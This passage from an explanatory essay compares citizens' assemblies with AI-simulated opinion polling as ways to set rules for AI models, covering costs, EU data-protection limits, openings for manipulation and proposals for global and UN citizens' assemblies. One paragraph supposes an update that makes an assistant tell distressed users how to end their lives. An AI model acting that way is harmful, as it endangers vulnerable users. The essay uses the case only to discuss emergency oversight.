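where F is the fixed cost of the evidence, N is the number of questions it serves, and c is the cost of simulating the answers to one more. With £80,000 of evidence, 2,000 questions a year and £2 in queries per question, each answer costs £42. An assembly that costs £400,000 and settles 20 questions costs £20,000 per question.

That comparison understates the cost of inference, because F/N is low only if the same interviews are informative about all 2,000 questions. In one test of simulated polling, the errors of more than 12 points occurred on newer or less prominent questions. A developer has to pay for more new surveys the more its questions differ from the ones people have answered.

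Checking the estimates for minorities is particularly expensive. To measure a group's opinion to within 5 percentage points, a survey needs about 384 people from that group. If the group makes up 2% of the population, an ordinary random survey would have to reach about 19,200 people to find them. A developer could save money by recruiting through organisations that the group's members belong to, but people who join organisations may not be typical of the group.

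AI also makes it cheaper to hear from real people. Fulay and colleagues' voice interviewer carried out more than 90 interviews of 45 minutes each in two days. Noema reports that Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. The Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026), which worked with the OECD to examine 50 uses of AI in public participation, reports that an AI tool in Cambridge, England, roughly halved the time needed to analyse written answers to a public consultation. As interviews get cheaper, a developer has less reason to guess what people would say. But an interview records what someone thinks now, and AI has done less to reduce the days people need to learn about an issue and argue over it.

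### Decisions that can wait

OpenAI usually writes its Model Spec to cover behaviour no more than about three months ahead, which is half the time the European panel took. If a panel on that timetable had advised OpenAI, its recommendations would have arrived 24 days after the company published its October 2026 version. By then, advice on how a particular feature should ask for permission might have been out of date, but a judgement about whether an assistant should give verdicts on euthanasia would still apply to the next model, and probably the one after.

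Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted properly. They are poorly suited to working out why an AI system has just failed, because that requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secret information. Officials have to act at once in an emergency, but an assembly could decide beforehand what they are allowed to do.

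If an update makes an assistant start telling distressed users how to end their lives, engineers should stop this within hours, without waiting for an assembly to meet. An assembly could decide in advance that the company must withdraw a model in such a case, even if millions of people rely on it, and could later judge whether the company acted quickly enough.

A standing body would shorten the wait for public input. Members of the citizens' council that Frazier proposes would serve two years, and the constitutions they chose would normally remain in force for the same length of time. If AI capabilities changed enough to make a constitution inadequate, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could recall the council and suggest amendments. The members would already know the subject, so a new question might take weeks instead of months. But initial training with materials compiled by experts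 in government and industry, followed by up to two years on the council, might make them think less like the public they came from.

Estimates from demographic data are more useful for the thousands of choices too small to justify an assembly. They could also help set an assembly's agenda by identifying the questions on which groups seem most divided. A wrong estimate would then waste an afternoon of the assembly's time, which is much less harmful than building a mistaken rule into a model.

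### Inferred beliefs under EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bars organisations from processing data that reveal political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs unless an exception applies. A person's view on euthanasia will often reveal a religious or philosophical belief. One exception is the person's explicit consent. Another covers research and statistics, if there are safeguards and a basis in law.

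The protection can extend to data that reveal such traits only indirectly. In case C-184/20, a Lithuanian ethics commission published officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. The EU Court of Justice ruled in August 2022 that a partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation, so the stricter rules apply. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct. A developer therefore can't defend a profile of someone's beliefs by arguing that the model is often wrong.

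These rulings leave open whether data becomes sensitive when it supports only a weak inference. A partner's name often reveals someone's sexual orientation, but being 70 is weak evidence of a person's view on euthanasia. If every weak inference counted, a list of ages would need the same protection as a list of party members. The risk is much clearer once a developer records its guess about a person's views next to their name.

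Something very similar happened in Austria, where from 2017 the national postal company used an algorithm and demographic data to estimate which political parties people were likely to favour, and sold lists of addresses to advertisers. One man discovered that the company had linked him to a party and was offended, although it had not passed on that information about him. He sued for €1,000. In case C-300/21, the Court of Justice ruled in May 2023 that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle someone to compensation. The person must have suffered harm, but there is no minimum level of seriousness.

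The GDPR does not apply to anonymous group estimates, such as a table showing that 30% of people over 65 support a rule. The survey records behind the table are usually personal data, so researchers still need consent or another legal basis to use them. Estimates for small groups may also not be anonymous. If a table shows that all three Buddhists in a village oppose the rule, anyone who knows them learns what each one thinks.

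A language model trained on personal data is harder to classify as anonymous than a table, because it may reproduce details about individuals. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advised in December 2024 that such a model is not automatically anonymous.

How a developer uses an estimate matters as much as where the estimate came from. A developer that uses the 30% figure to calculate national support is producing statistics. If it applies the same figure to one 70-year-old and has its assistant avoid the subject with her, it has created a profile of her beliefs. An agent that argues in someone's name needs such a profile, so its developer would normally have to obtain explicit consent and let the person see and correct the data. Fulay and colleagues built a simple version of this into their display, which showed participants where the model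 had placed them on every proposal and let them move the prediction with a control beside it.

AI companies already hold millions of conversations in which users mention their faith, politics and health. Inferring users' values from these conversations would cost far less than a survey, but it would be hard to justify under EU law without explicit consent, and the people who consented might differ from those who refused.

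Assemblies have to follow the same rules, since organisers who set quotas for ethnicity or religion collect sensitive data about every volunteer. Assemblies can comply more easily because volunteers fill in the form themselves and organisers can ask for consent on the same page. None of the four attributes that Mehr Demokratie lists for the European panel is specially protected.

### Openings for manipulation

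Someone who wanted a particular result could interfere with either method, but some kinds of interference are easier to notice than others.

| Method | Opening for manipulation | Could an outsider detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly | Leave an option off the agenda | Yes, if the organisers publish the agenda |
| Assembly | Slant the briefing or the choice of experts | Usually, from the published material |
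| Assembly | Lobby members privately | Only if a member reports it |
| Assembly | Steer the small groups | Sometimes, through observers or transcripts |
| Inference | Pick a model that leans the right way | Only if outsiders can run the same version |
| Inference | Adjust the wording of the prompt | Only if the developer publishes the prompt |
| Inference | Leave out an attribute | Yes, if the developer publishes the data and the method |
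| Inference | Try many versions and publish one | Hardly ever, unless the developer fixed the method in advance |

Leaving out a single attribute can change which side has a majority. In the earlier example of a rule against verdicts on euthanasia, support was 46.5% after weighting by age. An analyst who did not weight by age would report 51% and could truthfully say that a majority of respondents supported the rule.

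Trying many versions and publishing the most favourable is more powerful. Suppose a developer can build a simulation in 20 defensible ways, and the estimates vary around 46.5% with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, or 54%. The versions would share some errors, so the gain would be smaller. But the developer could do this in an afternoon for a few pounds, and everything it published about the chosen version would be true. To do the same with assemblies, it would have to convene 20 panels at £400,000 each and conceal 19 of them.

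The developer can remedy this by publishing its model, prompt, attributes and source data before it runs the simulation, and letting someone else repeat it. This works well for poststratification. With a commercial language model, outsiders may be unable to repeat the result a year later because the company has withdrawn that version.

Outsiders can observe more of European panels. For a panel on crisis preparedness earlier in 2026, the European Commission promised a livestream and recordings of the plenary discussions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens shape crisis strategy as 150 voices deliver final thoughts*. For the panel on democracy, the Commission invited outside observers to apply, according to its *EU Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience* (2026). These measures protect best against manipulation in speeches and briefings, and less well against a facilitator who repeatedly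 passes over the same person in a small group or a lobbyist who phones members between sessions. Outsiders would learn of such conduct mainly if a member complained, a safeguard that simulated citizens can't provide.

Both methods are easier to manipulate when anyone can contribute. AI can write thousands of different comments to an online consultation in the names of people who don't exist, whereas recruiters who knock on doors know that a real person answered. Agents that speak for people can also be exploited. In Anthis and colleagues' simulations, agents gained influence by writing longer messages and by speaking later, and a well-funded group could teach its supporters to use these settings without breaking any rule.

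### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Some supporters of citizens' assemblies want them to decide much larger questions than how a chatbot should answer. In June 2023, Landemore, Sorota and Tang argued for governing AI through randomly selected citizens in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. In September 2026, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed a citizens' assembly in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. It would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments.

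They begin from the fact that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have said that AI development should slow down, yet the race continues. Landemore and Tang compare the situation to a *stag hunt*, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but each player fears that the others won't. The payoffs to one AI company might look like this:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 0 |
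| Company races | 3 | 3 |

If p is the probability that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3, so the company should slow down if p is above 75%. Nobody has to force the company to do this, but it needs good evidence about what its rival is doing. Landemore and Tang argue that this requires verification of whether each company is keeping to the agreed pace, and a witness whom all sides believe. They doubt that evaluators can fill that role if the companies hire them and set the risk thresholds, because a rival government would have little reason to trust the result.

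The argument depends on the 3 in the lower left of the table, which is the payoff for racing while the rival slows down. If that payoff were 5, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Even perfect verification would then not be enough without penalties. Landemore and Tang think a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might end in disaster for everyone. A government that expects the lead to be permanent, or thinks the danger is small, would disagree.

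An assembly would also depend on inspectors to learn what happens inside data centres, and if China or the United States refused to admit them, the members would know no more than anyone else. Its composition might cause problems too. If 100 seats were allocated by population, about 17 members would come from China and 4 from the United States, and some members would come from countries where publicly contradicting the government is dangerous.

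Under Xiyue's division of tasks, such an assembly could most plausibly decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and what kinds of evidence should trigger a pause, leaving technical inspectors to judge whether a company has reached that point. Both governments could still ignore the assembly, but they would be rejecting a public standard that neither a rival state nor an AI company had written.

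Time is another obstacle, as Landemore acknowledged in a Noema article a month earlier. The article suggests starting with a consultation through AI chatbots, which could produce a draft statement of principles within months. People from different countries would then test and revise the draft in online discussions. Local and national assemblies would follow, with referendums where possible, and a final global assembly could approve or replace the text. The draft would still be available if events moved too fast for the later stages.

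Summarizing the input with AI is the quickest stage and the easiest to distort. The article cites a comparison by *The Economist* of 25 leading AI models with survey answers from 88 countries. It found that the models often held more extreme values than the average respondent and tended to narrow the range of the world's moral views. A summary by such models could make humanity look more uniform than it is. Landemore proposes having several models work on the text together and reporting results by region, so that disagreements stay visible. This would help less if all the models had the same bias.

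### The campaign for a citizens' track at the UN

Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, described a global assembly that was being set up to deal first with climate change. Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, reports that it has since brought together 100 people for the COP30 climate summit, and that they spent more than 40 hours learning about the subject.

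Tim Davies is part of a campaign to give citizens a permanent place in the UN's new talks on AI. The campaign asks the UN to choose questions that need wider public discussion, invite assemblies around the world to consider them, and tell participants what happened to their recommendations. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, by Davies, Field Reid and colleagues, proposes connecting local assemblies to the global talks through "docking points", fixed places in the process where officials must consider the public's conclusions. Relying on local assemblies would cost the UN far less than running a global one, though somebody would have to pay for them.

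One of Davies's examples suggests that such input can be gathered quickly and still have an effect. In 2025 Britain's Department for Education commissioned discussions about AI in schools, which teachers ran in their own classrooms using shared materials. More than 1,000 students gave their views in six weeks, and Davies reports that the project led to changes in the government's standards for generative AI in schools. However, the students were not a random sample, and the department had asked for advice on a subject it controlled, whereas the UN has much less power over AI companies.

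The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* lists support for "multistakeholder engagement" among the recurring themes. That phrase usually refers to involving companies, charities and universities, which can happen without any randomly selected citizens. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign organised sessions on a linked day of meetings, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and by September it was designing a toolkit for communities that want to hold their own assemblies.

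The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. A global panel that began recruiting in December 2026 and kept to the European timetable would finish in June, a month too late. Local assemblies could report in time, but only if the UN tells them soon which questions it wants answered and reserves a place on the agenda for their answers.
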